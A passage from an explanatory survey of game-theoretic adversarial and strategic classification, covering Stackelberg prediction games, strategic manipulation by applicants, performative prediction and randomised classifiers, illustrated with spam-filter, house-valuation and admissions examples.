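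The senders of the test emails wrote them between 1999 and 2010 without seeing any of these filters, and Brückner and Scheffer tested every filter on the same emails. The results show that filters trained to expect altered mail hold up better as spam changes over months and years. They don't show how the filters would perform against a sender who studies the deployed filter and responds to it, which is the situation the game describes. The near-tie with the Nash filter doesn't show this either, because committing first can only help if the sender responds to the commitment. A proper test would let a sender attack each filter separately.

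As with the Nash filters, accuracy improved most with small training sets and training was slow, though the linear version trained faster than the other game models.

### Exact solutions for squared loss

The logistic version gives the learner a local optimum at best. Later researchers found exact solutions by using squared losses, which suit models that predict a number. Suppose a house has a true price of *y*, and its owner would like the model to predict *z*. The owner reports altered features *x′* that minimise

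(prediction for *x′* − *z*)² + *g* × |*x′* − *x*|²

where *g* sets the cost of altering them. If the honest prediction is *s*, the prediction after the alteration is

(*s* + *αz*) / (1 + *α*), where *α* = |*w*|²/*g*

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the owner's target. Suppose the honest prediction for a house is £400,000 and its owner wants £500,000. If *α* is 0.25, the owner gets £420,000, and if *α* is 1, £450,000. The learner can reduce the owner's influence by giving the model smaller weights, but the model then responds less to real differences between houses.

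The learner minimises the squared error of this average over all the training examples. The problem isn't convex, because *w* appears in both the numerator and the denominator. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) credits Bishop and colleagues with the first exact method, published in 2020. That method guesses the lowest achievable error, checks the guess by solving a large convex problem (a semidefinite program), and narrows the range by bisection. In the experiments, it solved about 30 of these programs per run. Wang and colleagues showed that one is enough, and then reduced it to a simpler type of convex problem. Their fastest method was up to about 20,000 times faster than bisection.

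*Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) simplifies the problem further by changing the variables. Let

*u* = 2*w* / [√*g* × (1 + *α*)] and *v* = (*α* − 1) / (*α* + 1)

The altered prediction then becomes (√*g*/2) × (*u* · *x*) + (1 + *v*)/2 × *z*, where *u* · *x* is the weighted sum of the features with weights *u*. This is linear in *u* and *v*, and the definitions imply that |*u*|² + *v*² = 1. The learner's problem is therefore ordinary least squares with the solution restricted to a sphere of radius 1. For a given accuracy, the time needed to solve it is nearly proportional to the number of non-zero entries in the data.

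Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, give a newer algorithm for the sphere problem. They tested it on artificial data with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, in which about one entry in 10,000 was non-zero. The new algorithm took 0.7 seconds, an existing solver of the sphere problem took 1.3 seconds, and the 2021 method took 342 seconds. With 90,000 examples, the existing solver was faster, taking 2.8 seconds while the new algorithm took 9.0. On data with few zeros, the new algorithm was only about twice as fast as the 2021 method.

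These methods remove the main computational obstacle, but only for linear models with squared losses. Wei and colleagues leave other losses and highly nonlinear models to future work. Their experiments use simulated targets for the adversary and measure running time and closeness to the exact solution, so they provide no evidence about how real people would alter their data.

### When the adversary has several best responses

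The adversary has only one best response in both approaches because its cost rises with the squared distance. With other costs, it may have several best responses that affect the learner very differently.

The earlier example with a standard and a strict filter illustrates this. Suppose rewriting the batch now lowers the sender's payoff by 5 instead of 4. Under the standard filter, the sender gets 1 from leaving the batch plain and 6 − 5 = 1 from rewriting it, so it has no preference. The learner loses 1 if the batch is left plain and 6 if it is rewritten. Under the strict filter, the sender leaves the batch plain and the learner loses 4.

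An optimistic learner assumes that the adversary breaks ties in the learner's favour, so it would choose the standard filter and expect to lose 1. A pessimistic learner assumes the opposite and would choose the strict filter, because losing 4 is better than losing 6. Brückner and Scheffer's general formula is pessimistic, but their method makes the adversary's response unique, so there are no ties to break. Zemkoho (2026) observes in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* that the unique and optimistic versions are the most widely used and that the pessimistic one has received less attention.

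*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, by Benfield, Kunc and colleagues, drops the requirement that the adversary's response be unique. The adversary chooses how often each word should appear and generates new spam from those frequencies instead of altering existing emails. There is no transformation cost. The learner trains on ordinary emails and the generated spam. The algorithm looks for a point that meets the necessary conditions for a solution, but points that aren't solutions can meet them too.

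They trained filters on the oldest 2,000 emails of a collection covering 1993 to 2007 and tested them on each later year. Up to 2001, the filters were generally worse than ordinary logistic regression. They did better in later years, and from 2003 onwards at least one of them beat Brückner and Scheffer's model every year. On fake Amazon reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's model did better than the new filters from 2004 to 2006, but at least one of them matched or beat it each year from 2007, and all of them beat it from 2012 to 2014.

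"At least one" matters because the researchers tried seven amounts of generated data, from 5% to 25% of the spam or fake reviews in the training set, while a provider would have to choose one amount before seeing the later mail. The smallest amounts, 5% and 7.5%, worked best. Performance also depended heavily on the algorithm's starting word frequencies. Frequencies found in real messages worked best, since nothing else kept the generated messages realistic.

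In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) added a limit to keep the altered messages meaningful. They used the language model BERT to represent each email as a list of 128 numbers, and measured the similarity of two emails by the angle between their lists, with a score of 1 for identical directions. In their example, a spam email warning that the recipient's account had been compromised was reworded without changing its meaning. The new version evaded the filter and had a similarity of 0.992 to the original. A string of random letters had a similarity of only 0.735 but gave the adversary a lower loss (0.443, compared with 0.869 for the reworded email), so an adversary without the limit would send gibberish.

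A minimum similarity of, say, 0.9 rules this out. The researchers report that setting a minimum improved performance on average. Choosing the value is difficult because a provider rarely has both the original and altered versions of a spam email, so the researchers suggest trying a range of values.

*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) applies the same idea to predicted numbers. In its example, a homeowner understates the distance to the nearest train station to get a higher valuation. Without a limit on such changes, the owner would claim to live next to the station, which a surveyor would easily notice. The method alters the original features directly, so the learner can see which ones an adversary needs to change least and may want to verify those.

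Pessimism about ties probably explains little of the improvement in these models. In the 2025 models, the adversary alters each example separately, and both players' losses depend on an altered example only through its score or predicted value. All the adversary's best versions of an email have the same score, so they harm the learner equally. An optimistic learner would therefore choose the same filter as a pessimistic one. The 2024 paper's proof that the adversary has several best responses uses two settings of the adversary's parameters that generate the same email. The improvement more likely comes from letting the adversary change messages in ways that Brückner and Scheffer's model doesn't allow.

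### Several learners and one attacker

Spam senders and malware authors often aim the same message or program at many organisations. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) models this with several learners who choose linear models simultaneously. One attacker then sees all the models and picks a single set of altered inputs to use against all of them. The attacker wants every model's prediction to be close to the attacker's target, but incurs a penalty equal to the squared distance between the original and altered inputs, as in the squared-loss game above.

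The attacker makes an alteration once but benefits from it against every learner. If *n* learners all use the same weights, *n* × *α* replaces *α* in the formula for the altered prediction. In the house example with *α* at 0.25, an owner who deals with one surveyor gets a valuation of £420,000. An owner who sends one set of false details to four surveyors with identical models has reason to exaggerate more, and gets £450,000 from each.

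Each learner's weights affect the attack that all the others face. Tong and colleagues proved that the attacker's best response to any combination of models has an explicit formula. Substituting this formula into the learners' cost functions leaves a simultaneous game among the learners. The equilibrium is Stackelberg between the learners and the attacker, and Nash among the learners.

The learners' exact costs are too complicated to work with, so Tong and colleagues replaced them with upper bounds. The resulting game has exactly one equilibrium in which all learners use the same model, and a learner can find it by convex optimisation. The original game may have other equilibria. In their experiments, the equilibrium models withstood attacks much better than linear regression with the standard penalties on large weights. The theory assumes that the learners know the attacker's transformation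 cost and how often attacks occur, though Tong and colleagues relaxed this assumption in the experiments.

### Learning which adversary will respond

A learner may face different adversaries at different times and have to commit before knowing which one comes next. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026) study a leader who knows the possible types of follower and their payoffs, and who sees information before each round that helps predict the type. They give the example of AI providers, who deploy a model before users find harmful uses for it. Which kinds of attack are likely to work may depend on where the provider deploys the model.

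The leader can play well by predicting the follower's type and choosing the best strategy against it. The Littlestone dimension measures how hard this prediction is by the number of mistakes that even the best predictor makes in the worst case. The leader does not need to tell two types apart if the same strategy works well against both. Balcan and colleagues show that the leader can sometimes learn to play optimally even when the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

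The Stackelberg–Littlestone dimension is a new measure that also takes the payoffs into account. It gives upper and lower limits on the leader's regret, which is the total payoff the leader loses by not knowing each follower's type in advance. The result requires that some rule, from a set the leader already knows, determines the follower's type from the available information. If an adversary can choose both the information and the types without this restriction, the leader's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

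## When the people being judged adapt to the rule

People other than spam senders also respond to a published rule. Loan applicants, for example, open or close credit cards to raise their credit scores, and students retake entrance exams. Many of them deserve the decision they want, so a learner that guards against altered queries may also hurt people it should accept.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to admit children who will do well. The number of books in a household predicts this surprisingly well. But if the school publishes a rule that counts books, parents can buy books and leave them unread. Hardt and colleagues think keeping the rule secret is a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. Regulations sometimes require disclosure.

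They model the problem as a game in which the learner commits first, as in the Stackelberg prediction game. The learner publishes a classifier *f* that gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features *x* sees *f* and presents features *x′*, at a transformation cost of *c*(*x*, *x′*). If *h*(*x*) is the correct decision for the original features, the payoffs are

learner's payoff = the probability that *f*(*x′*) = *h*(*x*)

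person's payoff = *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

Acceptance raises a person's payoff by 2. Like the spam sender earlier, a person facing rejection therefore changes their features only if the changes needed for acceptance lower their payoff by less than 2. This learner's payoff is its accuracy on the whole population, whereas Brückner and Scheffer defined their equilibrium on the training emails.

Suppose a university admits applicants on a single score, and those with a true score of 60 or more are qualified. Each extra point takes effort equal to a tenth of the value of admission, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 10 points to get in. With a cut-off of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more gets in. With a cut-off of 70, only those with a true score of 60 or more get in, so the university admits exactly the qualified applicants. But those with true scores between 60 and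 70 now have to raise their scores to get a place they already deserved.

### When the best rule is easy to find

Moving the cut-off works whenever the cost is separable, which means that it has the form

*c*(*x*, *x′*) = the larger of 0 and *c*₂(*x′*) − *c*₁(*x*)

In the simplest case, every set of features has a price. People pay the difference to move to a more expensive set and nothing to move to a cheaper one. If a family has 50 books and wants to look like a family with 100, it pays for 50 more.

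With separable costs, the lowest-cost features that the classifier accepts are the same for everyone, and their cost alone determines who gets accepted. The learner therefore loses nothing by accepting all features at or above that cost, and only has to choose the cut-off. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm tries the cut-offs suggested by the training examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors after people respond. It gets as close as the learner wants to the best achievable accuracy, and runs efficiently even if the correct rule *h* is computationally hard to learn.

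The best achievable accuracy may still be low. Suppose the school also asks how often a family visits museums, and parents can exaggerate without effort or penalty. The best rule then ignores museum visits, even if honest answers would have predicted success well.

For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that getting very close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, even if the learner knows the correct decision for every person. Their result only covers an error that shrinks as the population grows, so an efficient method with a small fixed error may still exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient algorithm can find even a local optimum unless P = PLS, meaning that every problem in a standard class of local-search problems can be solved efficiently.

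Hardt and colleagues also tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of them spam. They set by hand how hard each of 15 features was to change, making it easy to add words and hard to remove a web address. Their classifier beat a linear support vector machine even when simulated spammers altered their reviews only slightly, or when changes were somewhat harder or easier to make than assumed. Real spammers might behave differently, and the researchers say they did not try to make the difficulty settings realistic.

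### What accuracy costs honest applicants

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure the harm to honest applicants by the social burden, the average cost a qualified person must bear to be accepted. They assume that people can lower their apparent chance of being qualified at no cost, and that raising it further always costs more. Under these assumptions, the social burden always rises when a learner becomes more accurate by anticipating people's responses.

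The table shows this for the university, assuming true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Cut-off | Unqualified people admitted, as a share of all applicants | Average points a qualified applicant has to add |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 0 |
| 65 | 5% | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0% | 1.25 |

Raising the cut-off from 60 to 65 removes half the errors and imposes only a quarter of the burden of a cut-off of 70. Milli and colleagues argue that many institutions should choose an intermediate cut-off. For example, an aid agency has to limit false claims after a disaster, but the people who most need help may find it very hard to change the features a classifier uses.

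They also give a new argument for the simultaneous game. Under their assumptions, its Nash equilibria form a range of cut-offs, with the Stackelberg cut-off at the top. In the university example, these cut-offs range from 65 to 70. At 65, applicants with true scores between 55 and 65 all present a score of 65, and half of them are qualified, so the university gains nothing by rejecting them. An institution at a Nash equilibrium can therefore impose a smaller burden than one that commits to the most accurate rule.

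The burden may also fall unevenly. Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study two groups, one of which can raise its scores less easily than the other. Suppose some applicants can't easily pay for test preparation, so adding more than 4 points isn't worthwhile for them. The perfect cut-off is 64 for them and 70 for everyone else, but the university must use a single cut-off. If it chooses 67, it admits unqualified applicants from the richer group with true scores between 57 and 60, and rejects qualified applicants from the poorer group with true scores between 60 and 63. Hu and colleagues prove that the errors go in this direction under any cut-off a rational learner would choose.

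Subsidising the poorer group can make both groups worse off. Suppose the university starts with a cut-off of 64 because it particularly dislikes rejecting qualified people. It then subsidises test preparation, so that poorer applicants can also afford to add 10 points. A cut-off of 70 now separates the qualified from the unqualified in both groups, so the university adopts it. A poorer applicant with a true score of 64 used to get in without adding any points and now has to add 6, which costs 60% of what admission is worth even with the subsidy. Richer applicants also have to add more points or lose their place. Nobody in either group gains, but the university gains if it spends less on the subsidy than it lost from its old mistakes.

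Milli and colleagues looked for a similar gap in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If gaining a point is equally hard for everyone, raising the lending threshold adds more to the burden on creditworthy black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers. Milli and colleagues took the difference in scores from real data but assumed how hard it is to gain a point.

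### Gaming and real improvement

These results assume gaming, in which people change their features but not their qualifications. Hu and colleagues have in mind test-preparation courses that teach tricks for a particular exam. But some applicants raise their scores by learning the subject.

If every extra point reflects real learning, the university should prefer the cut-off of 60. Applicants with scores between 50 and 60 study until they are qualified, and the university correctly admits them. A cut-off of 70 also produces no mistakes, but applicants between 50 and 60 no longer have a reason to study, and those between 60 and 70 have to do extra work to get in.

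The line between the two isn't always clear. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) let a person's true qualification depend on both their original features and their ability to change those features. A student who could reach a higher grade by working hard may then count as qualified from the start.

### How many examples a learner needs

When people respond to a rule, the number of examples a learner needs depends on how complex the outcomes are, meaning who ends up accepted. The strategic VC dimension measures this complexity and replaces the ordinary VC dimension. For the university the two are equal, since a cut-off of 70 on presented scores acts as a cut-off of 60 on true scores.

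*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) introduced the strategic VC dimension for people who may want different answers. For instance, some people preferred not to qualify for a COVID-19 test because they couldn't afford to miss work. With separable costs, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2, however complex the rules are. For linear rules on *d* features, it is at most *d* + 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension, when a given change costs everyone the same. If the cost can differ between people, the dimension can be infinite even with two features, and then no number of examples is enough to guarantee learning a good rule.

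Manipulation can raise the VC dimension even when everyone can change their score by the same amount. Suppose a learner has four possible rules for numerical scores: accept nobody, accept only 1.1, accept only 2.01, or accept only 1.11 and 2.11. No score appears in more than one rule, so the VC dimension is 1. If everyone can change their score by up to 1/3, a person at 1.33 can reach 1.1 and 1.11, and a person at 2.33 can reach 2.01 and 2.11. The four rules then produce all four combinations of decisions for these two people, so the dimension rises to 2.

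*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) extends this construction to a class with VC dimension 1 whose strategic VC dimension is infinite for any fixed distance that people can move. The paper also shows that such examples are unusual, because a class stays learnable if formulas using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both its rules and the possible moves. This condition covers linear rules, decision trees and neural networks with common activation functions, along with most standard measures of distance.

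Real improvement makes learning harder in a different way. Normally, a learner's mistake about a rare set of features adds little error, because few people have those features. But if the learner wrongly accepts them, many people may change to match them and still be unqualified. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proves that a finite strategic VC dimension doesn't guarantee learnability when people can improve, although in some cases improvement lowers the error. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) gives a positive result for a learner that can look up the true probability that a person with any given features is qualified. Few real learners could do that, because they have data on how past applicants turned out but not on how those applicants would have turned out after changing.

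### How many mistakes a learner makes along the way

A lender may have to learn while it makes real decisions, one applicant at a time. If no applicant alters their features and some rule in the lender's class of rules is always right, the worst-case number of mistakes is the Littlestone dimension *d* of that class. Cohen and colleagues studied the case where each applicant can switch to any of up to *k* other sets of features. They showed that the number of mistakes grows to about *d* × log *k* if the lender sees the original features before choosing its rule, and to about *d* × *k* if it sees only the altered features, after choosing. With *d* = 5 and *k* = 1,000, that is roughly 50 mistakes in the first case and 5,000 in the second, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

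The gap arises because the lender learns less from some mistakes than from others. When it wrongly rejects an applicant, it sees their original features, because an applicant who couldn't get accepted by changing their features had no reason to change them. But an applicant it wrongly accepts may have started with any of several sets of features.

Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, replaced these estimates with an exact count. Their measure is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force by choosing the applicants, while some rule in the class remains consistent with everything the lender has seen. It equals the best possible guarantee for any lender that doesn't randomise. For example, if everyone can imitate everyone else, any rule that accepts at least one set of features accepts all applicants. The lender then only has to find out whether to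 accept everyone or no one, which takes at most one mistake even if *k* is infinite.

Randomising helps only when there are few applicants. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) describes a lender that occasionally accepts everyone. Applicants then have no reason to alter their features, so the lender sees the original ones and can rule out many wrong rules at once. Over *T* applicants, a lender using this idea makes at most about √(*T* × *d* × log *k*) mistakes, which is fewer than *d* × *k* when *T* is small. Once *T* exceeds *d* × *k*², any lender can be forced to make on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes, whether or not it randomises.

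If no rule is always right, the usual measure is regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best single rule. Hutton and colleagues improved the best known growth rate of regret from roughly *T*^(3/4) to √*T*, the same rate as in ordinary online learning. To achieve this for large classes, the lender must sometimes use rules from outside the class it is compared against. Before each applicant responds, the lender must also reveal which rule it has drawn. If it keeps the draw secret, its regret can grow in proportion to *T*.

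### Models that change the data they will see

Strategic classification and the Stackelberg prediction game are both special cases of performative prediction, which also covers cases where a model changes the data it will be used on even though nobody is gaming it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation app can also cause a traffic jam by sending too many drivers down the fastest route.

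Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of data that follows when the learner deploys a model with parameters *θ*. The learner can aim for either of two goals:

- A model *θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on *D*(*θ*), the data that *θ* itself produces.
- A model *θ* is performatively optimal if its average loss on *D*(*θ*) is no higher than any other model's average loss on the data that the other model would produce.

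You can check whether a deployed model is stable by retraining on the data collected since it was deployed, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to models that haven't been deployed.

Suppose the university starts with a cut-off of 60, later finds out which applicants were qualified, and retrains each year using whole-number cut-offs. In the first year, applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 all present a 60, and almost none of them are qualified. A cut-off of 61 would have rejected them, so the university adopts it. The next year's applicants aim for 61, and the university moves to 62. The cut-off keeps rising until it reaches 65, where half of the applicants who raised their scores are qualified. Raising it again would have caused more mistakes on that year's data, so the university stops there, even though it still admits unqualified applicants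 with true scores between 55 and 60. Retraining never reaches the optimal cut-off, which is 70.

Retraining doesn't always settle down, as Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spam filter showed. Suppose a navigation app predicts the average travel time on a route, and drivers avoid the route when the prediction is high. If the actual time in minutes is 60 minus half the prediction, a prediction of 30 leads to an actual time of 45. If each retraining sets the prediction to the last actual time, the next predictions are 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and they approach 40. If drivers react three times as strongly, so that the actual time is 100 minus 1.5 times the prediction, predicting 40 still leads to an actual time of 40. But if the app starts at 38, the next predictions are 43, 35.5 and 46.75, and each error is larger than the last.

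In this example, retraining converges if changing the prediction by a minute changes the actual time by less than a minute. More generally, the loss must curve upwards strongly enough as the parameters move away from their best values, and the data must change little enough when the parameters change. Under certain assumptions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. Strategic classification often violates these conditions, because a tiny change in a cut-off can make a whole group of applicants change their scores or give up.

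The basic theory also assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first. In practice, they may take time to learn how a rule works. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. The researchers suggest that an institution facing gradual learning could start with the ordinary cut-off and raise it slowly, so that honest applicants don't face the full increase before many others have learned to game the rule.

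## Hidden information and randomised classifiers

To predict how a sender will respond to a filter, the learner needs to know how much the sender loses by changing a message. Providers rarely know this, and Brückner and colleagues found it difficult to estimate from past email. A provider may still have a rough idea, for example that most senders find rewriting hard and a few find it almost effortless.

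### A prior over the adversary's costs

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, made that rough idea part of the game. Their adversary has one of many possible types. A type specifies how much the adversary gains by pulling each prediction towards its own target, relative to the penalty for altering the data. The adversary knows its type, but the learner has only a prior, which assigns a probability to each type.

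The learner has to pick one set of weights *w* for all types. The adversary's strategy is a rule that gives the altered data for every type it might have. The two strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if

- *w* minimises the learner's average cost over all types, weighted by the prior, and
- for each type, the altered data minimise that type's own cost, given *w*.

If the prior puts all its probability on one type, this is the Nash equilibrium of the game with known costs.

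Preparing for a range of types differs from preparing for the average type. In the earlier house example, the valuation is an average of the honest £400,000, with weight 1, and the owner's target of £500,000, with weight *α*, which is large if the owner can easily alter the details. Suppose half of all owners never alter anything, so their *α* is 0, and the other half have an *α* of 3. The honest owners get £400,000 and the others £475,000, for an average of £437,500. A learner that assumed every owner had the average *α* of 1.5 would expect every valuation to be £460,000. It would overestimate the average distortion and miss the variation between owners.

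Großhans and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium, but only for squared losses. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, extended the result to other smooth convex losses, including the logistic loss common in spam filtering. Each extra type makes the game larger, because the adversary needs another full set of altered data. One of their algorithms updates the data for a single randomly drawn type at each step, so extra types don't make each step slower.

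Großhans and colleagues compared their equilibrium model with the Nash model, a worst-case model and ordinary linear regression. Guo and colleagues used a similar set-up on Spambase, a public email collection. They trained each model on 500 emails and tested it on 500 others, which a simulated adversary altered after drawing its type from the prior. The Nash model, which assumed the average type, and linear regression with a penalty on large weights both had fairly low errors when the types varied little but not when they varied a lot. Guo and colleagues' own method had the lowest errors and also beat the 2013 algorithm.

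The test was favourable because the simulated adversary always drew its type from the prior that the learner had used. Some of the new method's advantage over the other Bayesian method may also come from solving a different game. In the formula that Guo and colleagues minimise, the altered emails can change whenever the learner changes its weights, as in a game where the learner commits first.

### Drawing a classifier at random

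The learner can hide information too. Suppose it has two classifiers, A and B, and a sender has two ways of disguising spam. The table gives invented probabilities that the spam gets through.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack 1** | 90% | 20% |
| **Attack 2** | 10% | 70% |

If the learner always uses A, the sender will choose attack 1 and succeed 90% of the time. If the learner always uses B, the sender will choose attack 2 and succeed 70% of the time. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the learner would respond to attack 2 by switching to A, the sender would then switch to attack 1, and the learner would switch back to B.

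The learner can do better with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions from which a player draws at random. If it uses A with probability *p*, the chances of success are

attack 1: 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*

attack 2: 0.1*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 − 0.6*p*

Raising *p* makes attack 1 more successful and attack 2 less so. The learner therefore does best where the two are equal, at *p* = 5/13. Either attack then succeeds about 47% of the time, compared with 70% against the better fixed classifier. The sender gains nothing from knowing *p*, as long as it must choose an attack before learning which classifier the learner has drawn. The sender can also guarantee itself the same success rate by using attack 1 with probability 6/13, so this pair of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

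### What happens if the sender can try again

The 47% applies to a single attempt. Suppose the learner draws a new classifier for every query, and the sender can keep sending new versions of the message without penalty. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.53⁵, or about 96%.

If the learner keeps the same classifier for all of a sender's messages, the sender can still succeed by spreading its attempts over both attacks, because one of them will suit whichever classifier the learner drew. Making two attempts with attack 1 and three with attack 2 succeeds about 99% of the time.

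Randomising is more useful when failed attempts carry a penalty, such as a blocked account, because it greatly reduces the penalty needed to deter the sender. Against classifier B alone, the sender succeeds 70% of the time, so it will keep trying unless the penalty for a failure is more than 2.3 times the value of a delivery. Against the mixture, the penalty only has to be about 0.9 times that value.

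### Randomising over many filters

Randomising can also reduce how much legitimate mail a provider has to block to deter spam. The two-feature filter from earlier blocks a message when 3*a* + 4*b* is above 5. A sender who values delivery at 2 will move the spam at (3, 1) by 1.6 to get it through. If the provider lowers the limit to 2.5, the sender would have to move it by 2.1 and gives up, but the stricter filter also blocks legitimate mail with totals between 2.5 and 5.

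Suppose the provider instead applies the stricter limit to a random quarter of messages. A move of 1.6 now succeeds 75% of the time, so it is worth 1.5 on average, which is less than it costs. A move of 2.1 always succeeds but still costs more than 2. The sender gives up as before, and the provider blocks only a quarter as much additional legitimate mail. But if the sender can resend the altered message once for free, the move of 1.6 succeeds about 94% of the time and is worthwhile again.

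In the randomised game of Rota Bulò and colleagues, the learner picks a probability distribution over filter weights and the adversary picks one over altered data. Each tries to minimise its own expected cost. Real adversaries already randomise. Spam senders pad their messages with random dictionary words, and malware authors disguise known exploits with random strings. Choosing a filter at random reduces the adversary's expected payoff from each altered message, so the adversary has to make more changes to evade the filter as often as before.

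This game doesn't always have an equilibrium. One exists if both players' expected costs change continuously with both players' choices and each player's expected cost is quasi-convex in that player's own choice, which rules out separate valleys. Randomising hides only which filter the learner has drawn, and the learner still has to know the adversary's cost function.

Rota Bulò and colleagues tested the approach on handwritten digits, spam and malware in PDF files, using support vector machines. It gave a better trade-off between detecting attacks and raising false alarms than earlier classifiers designed to resist evasion, even when the attacks differed from those assumed in training. This makes the result stronger evidence than a test that used only the assumed attacks.

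### Thresholds on the attacker's reward

The learner also has to decide which classifiers to randomise over. With 20 possible kinds of behaviour, there are more than a million possible classifiers, each flagging a different set of behaviours. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio prove that under certain assumptions the learner needs only 21 of them. Each of the 21 flags every behaviour whose reward to an attacker reaches a certain threshold, and the learner draws the threshold at random.

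Their attacker keeps the reward from an attack even if the learner detects it, but loses a fixed amount when detected. The learner then gains that same amount, and it loses something when it flags an ordinary user. For example, suppose an app store is looking for malicious apps, and an app can show few, some or many ads. One app in five is malicious. When the store catches a malicious app, the app's owner loses 10 and the store gains 10. The store loses 5 when it wrongly flags an honest app. With these invented numbers, the equilibrium is as follows.

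| Ads shown | Malicious owner's reward | Share of honest apps | Share of malicious apps | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 2 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Some | 4 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Many | 6 | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The malicious owner gets 2 on average from every option. Showing some ads, for instance, brings in 4 but carries a 20% chance of losing 10. Each increase of 2 in the reward must therefore raise the chance of that loss by 20 percentage points. The store can achieve this by flagging nothing 60% of the time, only apps with many ads 20% of the time, and apps with some or many ads the other 20%.

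The attacker's choices also have to leave the store indifferent between flagging and not flagging. In every 100 apps, 8 are malicious with some ads and 16 are honest with some ads. If the store flags all 24, it gains 80 from the malicious apps and loses 80 from the honest ones. The same balance holds for apps with many ads, so malicious apps are split between some and many ads in the same 2 to 1 ratio as honest ones. Dritsoula and colleagues find that attackers generally copy the distribution of ordinary behaviour in this way, but only among the behaviours with the highest rewards.

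The result doesn't apply to a filter that blocks spam before anyone reads it, because a blocked message earns the sender nothing. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest fake news and malicious apps as better examples, since both can do harm before anyone catches them. They also assume that every detected attack carries the same penalty, which would not fit a tax fine that rises with the sum misreported.

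The learner in this game isn't sure whether it faces an attacker, but it knows what an attacker would want. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) make the attacker's objective unknown too. They show that threshold classifiers with only a few parameters can still describe every Bayesian equilibrium. This makes it practical to train approximately optimal classifiers even when the data have many features.

### Whether mixtures protect neural networks

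Researchers disagree about how much randomising helps deep networks. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied a zero-sum game in which the adversary incurs a small penalty for altering inputs, and proved that it has no equilibrium in fixed strategies. The adversary alters only the inputs that it can push across the decision boundary. The learner's best response is to change its classification in the affected area, but then the adversary's best response changes too.

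They also proved that a mixture can outperform any fixed classifier in this game. The learner finds the best attack on the fixed classifier and adds a second classifier that is the best response to that attack. An attack that works well on one of the two tends to fail on the other. Choosing between them at random, with suitable probabilities, gives a lower worst-case error than using the original classifier alone.

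Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the adversary randomise as well. They proved that approximate equilibria then exist under mild conditions on the loss. A learner that commits to a mixture of classifiers can get arbitrarily close to the error rate it would have if the adversary had to commit first.

One of their examples has two classes of points on a line, circles and squares. Half the points are circles, all at 0, and the rest are squares, split evenly between −1 and 1. One classifier labels only points left of −½ as squares, and the other labels only points right of ½ as squares. An adversary who can move each point by up to 1 can make either classifier wrong about every point. If the learner picks between them by coin toss, the adversary has to guess which way to move each circle, and the error rate falls to 75%.

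This example exaggerates the benefit of randomising because it allows the learner only those two classifiers. A classifier that always answered "circle" would be wrong only about the squares, so its error rate would be 50% under any attack. Meunier and colleagues' general result is only that the best mixture is no worse than the best fixed classifier.

The dispute is mainly about experiments. Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained one network adversarially and used it 80% of the time. They trained the other in the ordinary way on images altered to fool the first, and used it 20% of the time. The table gives the accuracy they reported.

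| Classifier | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 83% | 42% |
| Mixture | 80% | 55% |

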